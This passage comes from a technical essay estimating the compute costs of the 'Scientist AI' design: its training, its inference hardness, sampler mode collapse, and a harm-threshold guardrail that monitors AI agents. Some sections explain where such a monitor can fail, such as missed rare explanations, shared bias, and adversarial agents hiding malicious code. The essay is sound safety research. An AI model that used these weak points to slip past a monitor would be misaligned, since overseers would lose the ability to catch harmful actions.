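Suppose the network writes 50 tokens per second and trains on 16 million tokens per step, so 15 trillion tokens take about 940,000 steps. Writing a 1,000-token explanation takes 20 seconds. If that delays every step, the total delay is seven months. With 200-token explanations, the total delay is still about six weeks. For comparison, *Apertus* estimates that its whole 70-billion-parameter run could take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs.

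Adding chips doesn't reduce this delay much, because more chips can generate more explanations at once, but each explanation still has to be generated in order from start to finish. Developers can avoid most of the waiting by having some chips generate explanations while others train the network, as in Bartoldson and colleagues' system, but the network then learns from slightly older samples.

Writing also tends to use chips less efficiently than training does. For each new token, a chip must fetch the network's parameters from memory, and it does very little arithmetic with them unless it is writing many explanations at once. *It's All Training* assumes that the chips that produced the SYNTH corpus ran at 20% of peak speed. If writing runs at 20% and training at 40%, each FLOP of writing takes twice as much chip time as a FLOP of training. This raises the multiple of 5.1 to 5.3 and the multiple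 of 18.7 to 21.

### Scoring a theory takes inference too

The estimates so far assume that the network can score an explanation in a single pass. This may be reasonable for a specific explanation of a specific article, but it is less reasonable for general theories, which Scientist AI also has to compare.

A theory's score depends on its likelihood, but a theory usually leaves out many relevant details. The theory that a drug works doesn't specify how large the trial was, whether the researchers reported it honestly, or whether a journal would have published a negative result. The likelihood of an article about the trial is an average over all of these possibilities. Computing that average requires the same kind of sum that made the posterior intractable, so scoring a theory involves a second inference problem inside the first.

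One could estimate the average by sampling. A detailed theory might give the data probability 1 under one in 100 settings of the open details and probability 0 under the rest, so its average likelihood is 0.01. If a cruder theory gives the data probability 0.002 whatever the details are, the detailed theory's likelihood is five times as high.

If the system draws ten random settings for each theory, its likelihood estimate for the crude one is exactly 0.002. For the detailed theory, there is a 90% chance that none of the ten settings fits the data. If that happens, its estimated likelihood is zero, and the crude theory wins even though it is the worse explanation. With 500 draws, the chance that none fits falls below 1%, but the system has to do 50 times as much work.

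This is why a system with limited compute would prefer chemistry to quantum physics for large molecules. The 2025 paper points out that detailed theories often give high probability to only a few configurations of what we observe, and these configurations are easy to miss.

Sampling inside every training step, with ten inner samples for each of four theories, would raise the multiple of five to about 50 if each inner sample took as much compute as an explanation does. Bengio and colleagues instead want the inference network to estimate the likelihoods itself. If it does this well, one pass replaces all the inner samples.

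But the network then has to learn from scores that it helped to compute. Early in training it estimates likelihoods badly, so it may score the wrong theories too highly and generate misleading synthetic examples from them. As it improves, the scores change, and it has to correct some of what it learned from the old ones. Training on simulated pairs avoids this problem because the simulator supplies correct answers from the start. Training on the network's own scores may still work. Programs that learn games by playing themselves also improve by using their own imperfect estimates, though they can check those estimates against the actual result of each game. But the reliance on its own scores makes it risky to assume that the network will need the same number of training steps as a language model.

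The circularity also makes progress harder to measure. If the network consistently underestimates detailed theories, it can learn to match its own scores closely while remaining far from the posterior.

### How error falls with compute

Developers can always generate more synthetic examples to train Scientist AI, so someone has to decide when the network is accurate enough to stop.

Some training steps must also cover questions that don't come up in ordinary text. The 2026 paper requires training to give a minimum weight to questions about harm and include questions about what would happen if the system released a particular prediction. If these questions take up a tenth of training, covering the same amount of text takes 11% more compute.

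The larger uncertainty is how fast errors shrink. In many kinds of machine learning, error falls roughly as a power of compute:

error ∝ compute⁻ᵃ

Halving the error then takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute, and reducing it tenfold takes 10^(1/a) times as much.

| Exponent a | Compute to halve the error | Compute to reduce it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.25 | 16 times | 10,000 times |
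| 0.1 | About 1,000 times | 10 billion times |

Averaging independent random samples gives an exponent of 0.5. In the guardrail example, where the threshold was 1%, an error of one percentage point made the system useless and an error of 0.3 points was tolerable. Reducing the error from one point to 0.3 would take about 11 times as much compute with an exponent of 0.5, and about 170,000 times as much with an exponent of 0.1. The convergence assumption in the 2026 paper is compatible with either exponent.

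### What existing scaling curves can show

The best-known curves come from language models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues fitted a formula to the losses of more than 400 models. The formula adds a floor that no model can get below, a term that shrinks as the model grows, and a term that shrinks as the training data grow. It implies that when developers divide compute well between model size and training data, the gap above the floor is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.15. Halving the gap therefore takes roughly 90 times as much compute.

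Probabilities improve more slowly than the loss does. If the correct probability of a statement is p and the network is off by a small amount e, its log loss is higher than the minimum by about

e² / (2p(1 − p))

Halving the error e therefore means reducing the excess loss to a quarter. If the Predictor's excess loss fell as slowly as a language model's, this would take about 8,000 times as much compute.

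That figure is discouraging, but it isn't a forecast, because judging whether a statement is true is a different task from predicting the next word, and its errors may shrink faster or slower. The exponent also doesn't determine the size of the initial error. If a run of ordinary size already brought the Predictor within a fraction of a percentage point on most questions, slow progress after that would hardly matter. The language-model curves mainly show that one can't count on a few extra training runs to fix a Predictor that isn't accurate enough.

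Reinforcement learning is closer to Scientist AI's training in one respect, since the network also learns from samples it has generated. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments on it for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They found that as compute increased, performance followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. With their recommended method, ScaleRL, they could forecast the results of a 100,000-GPU-hour run from an earlier part of it.

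This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use smaller runs to estimate how much compute a large one would need. They also found that different training methods plateau at different levels of performance, so a method that does well in a short run can lose to another in a long one. The same could happen with posterior inference. Even if only the posterior perfectly minimizes an objective, a practical training method may stop improving well before reaching it.

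However, ScaleRL's curves measure how often a model solves problems correctly, and a model can score well on that without matching a posterior over solutions. So the curves show that sampled training can scale smoothly, but they don't provide an exponent for the accuracy claim.

Researchers could measure how error changes with training compute by training a series of prior-fitted networks, at least for priors simple enough that the exact posterior is known. TabPFN's rising benchmark scores are less useful for this purpose, partly because its versions may differ in architecture and simulated data as well as compute.

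Direct measurements also exist for amortized samplers, but for narrow problems. Neither the efficiencies of the gravitational-wave networks nor Liu and colleagues' test on three peaks gives a rate that one could apply to a general reasoner. The gap between FlowRL and GFlowRL in that test also suggests the rate depends heavily on the method.

LawZero could measure its own curve fairly cheaply. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and training a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens takes 100 times as many. At the earlier prices, the larger run costs about $17,000 for a language model and about $320,000 with the highest step cost in the table. Over that range of compute, an exponent of 0.5 would reduce the error tenfold, and an exponent of 0.1 by only a little more than a third. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated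 computing resources for training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI. It didn't disclose the amount, but even a modest donation could cover such a series of runs.

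## Finding the explanations and keeping them all

More training reduces a sampler's errors only on explanations that it has some chance of producing. In the earlier example with the objects A, BA and BB, a network that stopped producing BB could still reach zero loss on the other two. Its estimate of the total score would be too low, but in a real problem nobody knows the true total, so nobody could tell from the estimate that BB was missing.

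A sampler that learns only from its own output can correct such a mistake only by producing BB again. If BB's probability has fallen to one in a billion, that takes about a billion samples on average.

Bengio and his coauthors concede this in their 2025 paper, comparing training to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, where altitude stands for probability. The searcher can use the terrain to guess where other mountains might be. But the only way to be sure of finding every highly probable theory is to try every possible one, which would take far too much computation.

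### How much a hint is worth

Suppose a theory takes 50 bits to write down, about six characters of text. Only one of the 2⁵⁰ possible theories fits the data, and all the others get the same negligible score. A wrong guess doesn't help narrow the search beyond ruling out that one theory, so finding the right one takes about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ evaluations on average, half of 2⁵⁰.

A training run on 15 trillion tokens covers 15 billion passages of 1,000 tokens each. With four explanations per passage, it scores 60 billion explanations. The search would take more than 9,000 such runs, and each extra bit would double the number of runs. MCMC would do no better, so this limit applies to search in general and isn't specific to amortization.

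The search needs far fewer evaluations when the score gives partial hints. If the theory has five parts of ten bits each, and the score shows when each part is right, the search takes about 2,600 evaluations. If the score responds to every bit, it takes about 50. So the computation needed to find an explanation depends much more on how the score treats partly correct explanations than on how many explanations there are.

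Real questions probably vary a lot in how much a partly correct explanation predicts. A half-right theory of a disease often predicts some of the symptoms, so researchers can improve it step by step. But if two people conspired, a theory that includes only one of them may explain nothing. A network can also use what it learned from other questions to guess where good explanations tend to be, which proponents claim is its main advantage over MCMC. That helps only if the questions have something in common.

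### Starting from human theories

The remedy in the 2025 paper is to give the system all existing scientific theories as hypotheses and let it score them. Bengio and his coauthors note that this ensures the system doesn't overlook a better theory that people have already proposed, but doesn't guarantee that it will discover a new one.

The 2026 design includes part of this remedy, because the Explainer must consider whether any claim in a query is true. Bengio and colleagues would also treat published theories as hypotheses, without requiring the system to accept the scientific consensus. Samples from people can also help training a great deal, as the 50 written-out solutions did in the arithmetic task described earlier.

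Seeding the search would also take little compute. Scoring a million theories on 1,000 passages each with a 70-billion-parameter network takes about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, or 2% of the baseline training run. This assumes one pass is enough to score a theory on a passage, which may be optimistic.

The bigger limitation is that most of the explanations the system needs are specific to one situation. A guardrail that reviews an order for laboratory chemicals needs explanations of why this customer might want them, and no library contains those explanations. The system could build them by combining familiar motives and circumstances, but then it has to search again, and there are about 8 trillion ways to choose just five statements from a list of 1,000.

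### What the hardness theorems rule out

A Bayesian network is a model, like the lawn example, in which a table gives the probability of each unknown for every combination of its direct causes. Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, as Huggins explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2013). This means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that no fast algorithm exists for NP-hard problems.

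Approximate inference is also NP-hard in the worst case, as Dagum and Luby proved in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* (1993). According to the textbook chapter *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, getting within a fixed error of less than 0.5 is NP-hard, although always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5. Roth showed in 1996 that getting within a constant factor of the right probability is as hard as counting all the solutions to a problem, which theorists believe is harder still.

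The search for one theory among 2⁵⁰ shows why a rough answer is no easier. Suppose 50 coin tosses pick a theory at random, and an alarm goes off if the theory fits the data. The alarm also goes off by accident with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Given the alarm, how likely is it that the tosses picked a fitting theory? If no theory fits, the answer is 0. If one does, the tosses had a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of picking it, about a quadrillion times the chance of a false alarm, so the answer is almost exactly 1. Even an estimate that is off by 0.4 would show whether a fitting theory exists. The test for fit could be the solution check for any problem in NP.

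Amortization doesn't avoid this result. Suppose that for every problem size, a network could answer all queries of that size to within 0.4, with a number of parameters that grew only polynomially with the size. We could then turn any NP problem into an alarm question, run the network once and check whether its answer was above 0.5. This would put all of NP within P/poly, the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve. Nearly all complexity theorists believe this is false too. The argument holds however much computation went into finding the network's parameters, so more training can't get around it.

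Similar results apply directly to language models. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of finding the probability that a text of a certain length ends with the word "love", which requires summing over every text that could come before it. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) also notes that conditioning on a property of a whole text can be hard even when each next-token probability is easy to compute. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a stronger result, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms. It shows that there is a fast language model and an easily checked rule for which no fast language model can produce all and only the first model's texts that obey the rule, let alone with the right probabilities.

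Even when a small, accurate network exists, training may not find it. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (2025) studies patterns that a machine with a limited number of internal states can recognize. The learner sees which symbols may come next at every point in each example. Under standard assumptions, no fast training method, including those for neural networks, can learn all such patterns even slightly better than guessing.

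### Are real questions easier?

Proponents can reply that worst cases hardly matter. Their convergence assumption covers only the queries people are likely to ask, and allows errors on a shrinking share of those, so the P/poly argument doesn't contradict it. The successes in astronomy and on tabular data also support this reply, since inference can be hard in general and still work well on the problems people actually have.

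Theory also supports this. Dagum and Luby's *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (1997) connects the hardness result to networks that may contain extreme probabilities, arbitrarily close to 0. As Huggins describes it, their algorithm is fast when no probability changes too much as its direct causes change. The lawn example narrowly fails this condition. The grass is wet with probability 0.99 after both rain and sprinkling but 0 after neither, so the ratio between the two probabilities is infinite. If dew wet the grass on 1% of the nights without rain or sprinkling, the ratio would be 99.

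Scientist AI would often fail to meet the condition too. Its data is supposed to include mathematical proofs and program outputs, for which the correct probability is exactly 0 or 1. Huggins identifies such near-certainty as the main source of difficulty. A lot of moderate evidence can have a similar effect. One hundred independent observations, each twice as probable under one explanation as under another, together favour the first by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

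Factoring is a good test of the reply because it is thought to be hard for typical numbers, not only in the worst case. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) assumes that no fast algorithm can recover two large enough primes from their product more than 1% of the time. A program can easily generate correct documents that state a product and then its factors, because it can choose the factors first. But an ordinary language model has to write from left to right, so it would have to factor the product. Under the paper's assumption, the distance between its output distribution and the correct one is at least 0.99, on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

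Training on simulated pairs would therefore fail here, even though the pairs are easy to generate, unlimited and always correct. A network that can't factor could still give calibrated probabilities. For example, it could give a 25% probability that the smaller prime ends in 7, since a large prime must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. But the posterior probability is either 0 or 1, so this estimate would always be off by at least 0.25.

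Few people need to factor large numbers, but hidden causes are common in security. Someone may encrypt a message to hide its contents or disguise malicious code to hide what it does. A guardrail would sometimes face an AI agent with a similar motive. Bengio and colleagues' guarantees don't cover adversarial queries. The reply is probably right about most everyday questions and weakest for the ones a guardrail most needs to answer. Even where it is right, it doesn't show that a language model's training budget is enough.

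### Methods for finding more modes

A sampler can do much better if it learns from more than its latest output. Replay stores old samples and trains on them again, usually choosing those with high scores or high losses. Local search removes the last few pieces of a finished object, rebuilds them, and keeps the new version if it is better. Both mostly explore near objects the sampler has already found.

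*Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) adds a second network, the teacher, which learns to propose objects on which the main sampler has a high loss. The method gives extra weight to objects that the sampler produces too rarely. Unlike replay, the teacher can propose new objects by generalizing from the sampler's earlier mistakes.

The tests used grids where the sampler starts in one corner and at each step either moves or stops. A region in the middle has moderate scores, while the modes score about 20 times higher and are surrounded by squares that score almost nothing. The table shows how many modes each method found on two grids, averaged over five runs.

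| Training method | Two dimensions, 2,601 modes | Four dimensions, 1,296 modes |
|---|---|---|
| Own latest samples only | 734 | 17 |
| Occasional random moves | 673 | 24 |
| Replay of high-loss samples | 2,055 | 47 |
| Replay of high-score samples | 2,165 | 120 |
| Teacher | 2,453 | 247 |

The teacher found about 15 times as many modes as the basic method on the larger grid, but it missed 81% of them. Simple methods can also solve these problems easily. Kim and colleagues allowed 96,000 score evaluations on the smaller grid, which has only 65,535 stopping points, so checking every point would have taken fewer evaluations. On the larger grid, they allowed 384,000 evaluations for about a million points. Picking 384,000 points at random would hit about 400 modes, although it wouldn't train a network that could produce them again.

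Finding more modes didn't always bring the sampler closer to the target either. We can measure the error by summing the absolute differences between the sampler's distribution and the target over all stopping points, which gives 0 for a perfect match and 2 for no overlap. The teacher reduced this error from about 1.14 to 0.62 on the smaller grid, but it stayed at about 1.70 on the larger grid.

The teacher did better than the basic method on two standard tests with continuous variables. The researchers used each sampler's output to estimate the total score, and this estimate is too low if the sampler misses modes. On the first test, with 25 peaks in two dimensions, the basic method's estimate was about 37% of the true total, and the teacher's was over 99%. On the second, a 32-dimensional problem, the figures were 7% and 98%. The better of two conventional samplers reached 98% on the first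 test and 75% on the second, so amortized sampling with good exploration gave the closer estimate on both.

Better exploration takes more computation per step. In these experiments the teacher had the same architecture as the main sampler, so training both roughly doubled the computation needed to update the networks. Kim and colleagues warn that in much larger spaces the teacher may fail to cover the modes that the sampler misses. They suggest using several teachers, which would take still more computation.

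### Can training find what the base model can't sample?

Language models offer a more realistic test, because ordinary pretraining narrows the search for good explanations. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) analyses how much this helps. The target is the kind of posterior described earlier, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

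They define the coverage coefficient as the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the target and its probability under the base model. In Bayesian terms, it measures how far the evidence can raise an explanation's probability above its prior. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that explores by sampling from the model needs at least about as many samples as this coefficient, unless the reward is too weak to change probabilities that much. If the evidence raises an explanation's probability from one in a million to one half, the bound is about 500,000 samples.

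The search can be faster if it gets useful feedback along the way. Foster and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, a method can explore token by token, with a running time that depends on how well the base model covers each token. If the right explanation has 20 tokens and the base model gives each a probability of one half, the coefficient falls from about a million for the whole explanation to 2 for a single token.

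*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the base models they started from, and researchers have since disputed whether such training finds new solutions in practice. The paper used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

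An example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 60% and 0%. The average success rate with one attempt rises from 6% to 30%. With 128 attempts, though, the base model almost always solves A and solves B 92% of the time, while the trained model never solves B.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' successes in mathematics after many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved in one benchmark. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. They found the same crossover in programming, where guessing is much less likely to succeed. Training on a stronger model's solutions, in contrast, extended what a model could solve.

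*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite but identifies the same cause. If a model never solves a problem, it has no successful attempt to learn from. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) likewise describes exploration as a key bottleneck. A curriculum trains the model on easier problems first so that it can then solve harder ones. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, and each of three stages makes success 100 times more likely, then a few hundred attempts could replace a million. This works only if someone can supply suitable intermediate problems.

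The most detailed evidence so far favours the sceptics. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models of up to 32 billion parameters with their base models on physics and mathematics. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or solving familiar kinds of problems more reliably. Problems that the base model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time still has a 66% chance of failing all eight attempts, so new abilities may have contributed even less. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang took more samples or read the solutions.

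Yang also ran an experiment relevant to seeding the search with human theories. He trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved, and supplied the missing physical setup in five different ways. The help affected the model during training, but when the model faced new problems without it, it did not do measurably better than a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. This suggests that giving a model good ideas during training may not teach it to find similar ones on its own, though this was one small experiment, and Scientist AI could keep human theories available when it answers queries.

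These results come from models far smaller than the largest ones, trained to produce correct answers rather than to match a posterior. Longer training may also achieve more, as another team reported, according to Yang. But a posterior sampler that trains mainly on its own output has the same difficulty with explanations that it almost never produces.

### How samplers lose variety

A sampler can also lose explanations if training concentrates nearly all the probability on a few answers. Researchers call this entropy collapse. Entropy measures how evenly the sampler spreads its probability, and is highest when all answers are equally likely.

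Reinforcement learning can cause this even when it rewards every correct answer equally. Suppose a model has two correct answers, A and B, and gives A 30% of the time and B 3% of the time. The other 67% of its answers are wrong. In the simplest form of training, each answer's update is proportional to how often the model already gives it, so A gets ten times the boost B gets. By the time the model is right 98% of the time, A has risen to 97% and B has fallen to about 1.1%. B's share of the correct answers has dropped from one in 11 to one in 92, and the entropy has fallen from 0.73 to 0.16.

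The decline in pass@k directly measures such a loss in real models. Yue and colleagues found that as training continued, success with one attempt rose while the share of problems solved in 256 attempts fell. They found only small differences among six reinforcement-learning algorithms. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) also cites several teams that found reinforcement learning reduces diversity.

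Training a sampler to match a distribution removes the incentive to concentrate on one answer. If A and B explain the evidence equally well, B should still make up one in 11 of the correct answers, as it does in the original model. This kind of training worked almost perfectly in the random-number task described earlier.

But that task had only 101 possible answers, and the right objective isn't enough when modes are hard to find. The basic sampler in the experiments by Kim and colleagues used trajectory balance, yet it found only 17 of the 1,296 modes. Distribution matching trains a network to keep every explanation it has found, but the network can still lose one it has stopped sampling. Replay helps because it keeps explanations found earlier in the training data.

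### The price of a missed explanation

Losing an improbable explanation matters most when it involves serious harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the person ordering chemicals wants to make a weapon, and all the other explanations are harmless. The posterior probability of harm is then 1%, the threshold at which the guardrail in the earlier example blocks an action. If the Explainer's samples never include the weapon explanation, averaging over them gives a probability of harm of zero.

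The chance that an explanation with probability p appears at least once in n independent draws is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

It takes 299 draws to have a 95% chance of including an explanation whose probability is 1%. If the sampler has shrunk that probability to 0.01%, it takes about 30,000. With only 16 draws, a perfect sampler would include the weapon 15% of the time, and the sampler that shrank its probability would include it 0.16% of the time. Reweighting the samples can correct the average over many runs, but most single runs would still miss the danger.

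Proponents can reply that the Explainer isn't the only safeguard. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a way to save computation rather than an independent source of truth, and the Predictor can also estimate the probability of harm directly. A well-trained Predictor might therefore assign a high probability to harm even if none of the Explainer's outputs include a weapon.

But the Predictor learns about unobserved causes largely from the explanations that the Explainer proposes during training. Suppose this kind of danger is relevant to one passage in a million, and the Explainer proposes one explanation per passage. In a run with 15 billion passages, a correct sampler would propose the dangerous explanation about 150 times, while the shrunken one would propose it once or twice.

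## What each query costs after training

The network uses computation every time it answers a query, as well as during training. How much Scientist AI would use per query depends on whether the Predictor answers directly or averages over the Explainer's statements. Bengio and colleagues call these modes "system 1" and "system 2", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for fast intuition and slow, deliberate reasoning.

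### One query, answered directly and by averaging

Suppose a chemical supplier wants the probability that a customer's order will be used to hurt someone. The order and the customer's record take up 1,000 tokens, and the question takes 20. To answer directly, the network processes all 1,020 tokens in one forward pass. A network with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs for this pass, which takes about a third of a second on one chip and costs a fiftieth of a cent at the prices assumed earlier.

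The averaged answer takes more steps:

1. The network reads the order and the record, as before.
2. The Explainer writes a few statements that bear on the question, such as "the customer has a working laboratory" and "the customer has bought the other ingredients elsewhere".
3. The Predictor gives the first statement a probability, say 0.8, and the system draws "true" or "false" with that probability. It then does the same for the next statement, taking the first result into account.
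4. The Predictor estimates the probability of harm, given the order and these truth values.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 many times and returns the average of the harm estimates.

This estimates the marginalization sum from the lawn example by sampling. Because the system draws situations in proportion to their probability, an unweighted average approaches the exact answer as the number of samples grows.

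If the statements take 200 tokens in total, one round processes about 420 tokens: 200 to write the statements, 200 to judge them and 20 for the question. A hundred rounds plus one reading of the order take 43,000 tokens, which is 42 times as many as the direct answer but still costs less than a cent.

The slower mode may be more accurate, which is the reason to use it. Bengio and colleagues warn that answers from a single forward pass can be incoherent, and unreliable on unfamiliar questions. They give the example of a mathematical conjecture, where a good proof sketch can justify more confidence than the network's immediate estimate. Each step of a sketch is easier to judge than the whole conjecture.

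However, they use the same symbol, Q, for both kinds of answer, so their convergence assumption doesn't specify which kind has to come close to the posterior. Averaging makes it easier to meet the accuracy claim, while direct answers make it easier to meet the claim about compute per query. The full benefit of amortization requires one kind of answer that is accurate and also takes little compute.

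In principle, training removes the need for averaging, because the objective reaches zero only when the direct answer equals the posterior, which averaging can't improve. If averaging still makes a trained system's answers much better, training has left some of the inference for query time.

### How many rounds the average needs

The typical random error of an average is

error = s / √n

where n is the number of rounds and s is the spread (the standard deviation) of the values being averaged.

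Suppose the correct probability of harm is 0.001 and we want a typical error of 20% of that, or 0.0002. The crudest method is to draw "harm" or "no harm" at the end of each round and count how often harm comes up. Each draw has a standard deviation of √(0.001 × 0.999), about 0.032, so the method needs about 25,000 rounds, of which only about 25 would end in harm.

Averaging the Predictor's probabilities works better, because each round then contributes a graded estimate. If the spread of these probabilities is twice their mean, or 0.002, 100 rounds are enough. This happens, for example, if the probability of harm is 0.5% under a fifth of the explanations and zero under the rest.

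But a spread that small is a favorable assumption. Suppose a share p of the explanations carry some risk, all of them the same amount, and the others carry none. For a relative error r, the number of rounds is then

n = (1 − p) / (p × r²)

Every row in the table has the same overall probability of harm, 0.001, and the same 20% error.

| Explanations that carry any risk | Probability of harm under each | Rounds | Tokens processed | Price |
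|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 100 | 43,000 | Under $0.01 |
| 2% | 5% | 1,225 | 516,000 | $0.10 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 12,475 | 5.2 million | $1.03 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 24,975 | 10.5 million | $2.06 |

In the last row, the graded estimates are all 0 or 1, so they are no better than yes/no sampling. Serious harms are probably closer to the bottom of the table than the top. Most explanations of a chemical order are entirely innocent, and a few are very alarming. A supplier might pay $2 to check an unusual order, but nobody would pay that to check every chatbot question.

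Developers could cut these numbers by drawing alarming explanations more often than their probability warrants and then giving them less weight, which is how astronomers correct their gravitational-wave networks. In the third row, the alarming explanation has a probability of 0.2%. If the system considered it in half of the rounds and gave each of those rounds 1/250 of its usual weight, it would need 25 rounds instead of 12,475. The weights have to be right, though, and they depend on the 0.2% figure, which now comes straight from the Predictor. If that figure should have been 0.4%, the final answer will be half of what it should be.

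### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Every round uses the same trained network, so the rounds can share an error, and averaging doesn't remove an error that they all share. If b is the shared error, usually called the bias, the typical total error is

√(b² + s² / n)

Suppose the Predictor's estimate of harm is half the correct value under every explanation. The average then settles at 0.0005 instead of 0.001. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 takes a hundred times as much computation but reduces the typical total error only from 0.00051 to 0.00050, or about 2%.

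An explanation the Explainer never proposes has the same effect, since it is missing from every round. Extra rounds can be misleading, because the estimates will agree more and more closely on the wrong number.

A small bias can also compound over a long argument. Suppose a proof sketch has ten steps, and each should get a probability of 0.99 if the previous ones are right. The whole sketch then holds with probability 0.90. If the Predictor assigns each step 0.999 instead, the sketch gets 0.99, so an error of less than one percentage point per step becomes an error of almost nine points overall. Sampling more sketches wouldn't help if the Predictor is overconfident about those too.

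Bengio and colleagues reply, in part, that the training objective penalizes the Predictor when its probabilities for the steps and for the conclusion are inconsistent. An argument that looks plausible at every step but reaches a bad conclusion should therefore raise the loss somewhere. This is a good reason to expect well-trained systems to make fewer such errors, but it doesn't help with the errors that remain when training stops. Extra computation at query time can make up for some missing training, for example when a direct answer needs more steps than one forward pass allows, but it can't correct what the network has learned wrongly.

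### What the guardrail adds

The safety design multiplies the number of calls to the Predictor. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the probability at 55%. Before releasing that number, the system queries the Predictor for the probability of a designated harm if the user gets the answer and if the user gets nothing. The probability of harm with the answer is 30%, so the system withholds the answer.

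That makes three calls: the prediction, the harm with release and the harm without. The 2026 paper compares the two harm estimates on the scale of log-odds, where a probability h becomes log [h / (1 − h)]. The system withholds the answer if

log-odds of harm with release − log-odds of harm without release ≥ α

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. If the harm without release had a probability of 0.1%, the difference in the toxin example would be about 6.1, which means that the answer multiplies the odds of harm by about 430. No careful averaging is needed to see that this is too much.

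Closer cases need much more accurate estimates. At low probabilities, a 20% error in a harm estimate moves its log-odds by about 0.2. If two separate estimates each have an error of that size, the difference in their log-odds is typically off by 0.28, or roughly 28% in the change in the odds.

The system can avoid most of this by using the same explanations for both estimates. Suppose a fifth of the explanations involve a dangerous user, who has a 0.5% chance of causing harm without the answer and a 0.6% chance with it. Releasing the answer raises that user's chance of causing harm by about 20%, which two separate averages of 100 rounds could easily miss. If the system instead asks both questions under the same explanation in each round, every risky round shows the same 20% rise and the random error cancels. A bias that halves both estimates also cancels. The system can reuse the explanations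 because releasing an answer can change only the Predictor's predictions about the future, so the user's past and present motives are the same in both cases. Pairing also saves computation, since each round needs just one more 20-token question instead of a new set of explanations.

Pairing may be essential, because many small risks can add up. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the threshold for one answer from the limit for the whole deployment, and suggest dividing that limit among the answers. If the designers let the odds of harm double over 1,000 answers, each answer can add only about 0.0007 to the log-odds. An error of 0.28 is 400 times as large, and reducing it to that size by averaging alone would take about 170,000 times as many rounds.

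Suppose instead that the guardrail monitors another AI agent, which writes 500 tokens for each action. If the guardrail has already processed everything that came before, it reads those 500 tokens and answers two 20-token questions about harm, so it processes about as many tokens as the agent wrote. With a network of the same size, direct monitoring roughly doubles the compute needed to run the agent, consistent with the doubling Bengio accepted in his interview. With 100 paired rounds per action, the guardrail processes 89 times as many tokens as the agent.

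One compromise is for the guardrail to answer directly most of the time and average only when the direct estimate is close to the threshold. If that happens for 1% of actions, the guardrail processes about twice as many tokens as the agent, which seems acceptable. But if the direct estimate is wrongly far below the threshold, the guardrail won't run the slower check that could correct it.

### Predictions that change what they predict

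Some answers become wrong once people have heard them. A forecast that the shops will run out of bottled water can send people out to buy it. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a released prediction q to satisfy

q = Q(y | x, if the system releases q)

which means that the Predictor would still give the same answer after allowing for the effect of giving it. A value with this property is called a fixed point.

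Suppose the shops have a 20% chance of running out if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast adds half a point to that chance. A forecast of 20% makes the true chance 30%, and a forecast of 30% makes it 35%. If the system keeps feeding the result back in, it gets 37.5%, 38.75% and 39.4%, approaching the fixed point of 40%. Getting within one percentage point takes five extra calls. A better search would fit a line through the first two results and find 40% immediately, but only because the effect in this example is linear.

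Other cases are harder because they have more than one fixed point, or none. A forecast about a bank run might have two, one where the forecast is low and depositors stay calm, and one where it is high and they panic. The system can then compare the predicted harm from each, which takes another harm estimate per fixed point. If drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a traffic jam is above 50%, and fill it otherwise, there is no fixed point, because no forecast matches the chance of a jam that results from it. The system would have to look for the forecast that comes closest to matching. Checking every whole percentage from 0 to 100 takes 101 calls, or over 4 million tokens at 100 rounds per call.

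Few questions have answers that change when they are published. Publishing a chemical's boiling point doesn't change it, and one extra call is enough to confirm that. For most queries, the number of rounds matters much more than the search for a fixed point.

### Cheap compared with what?

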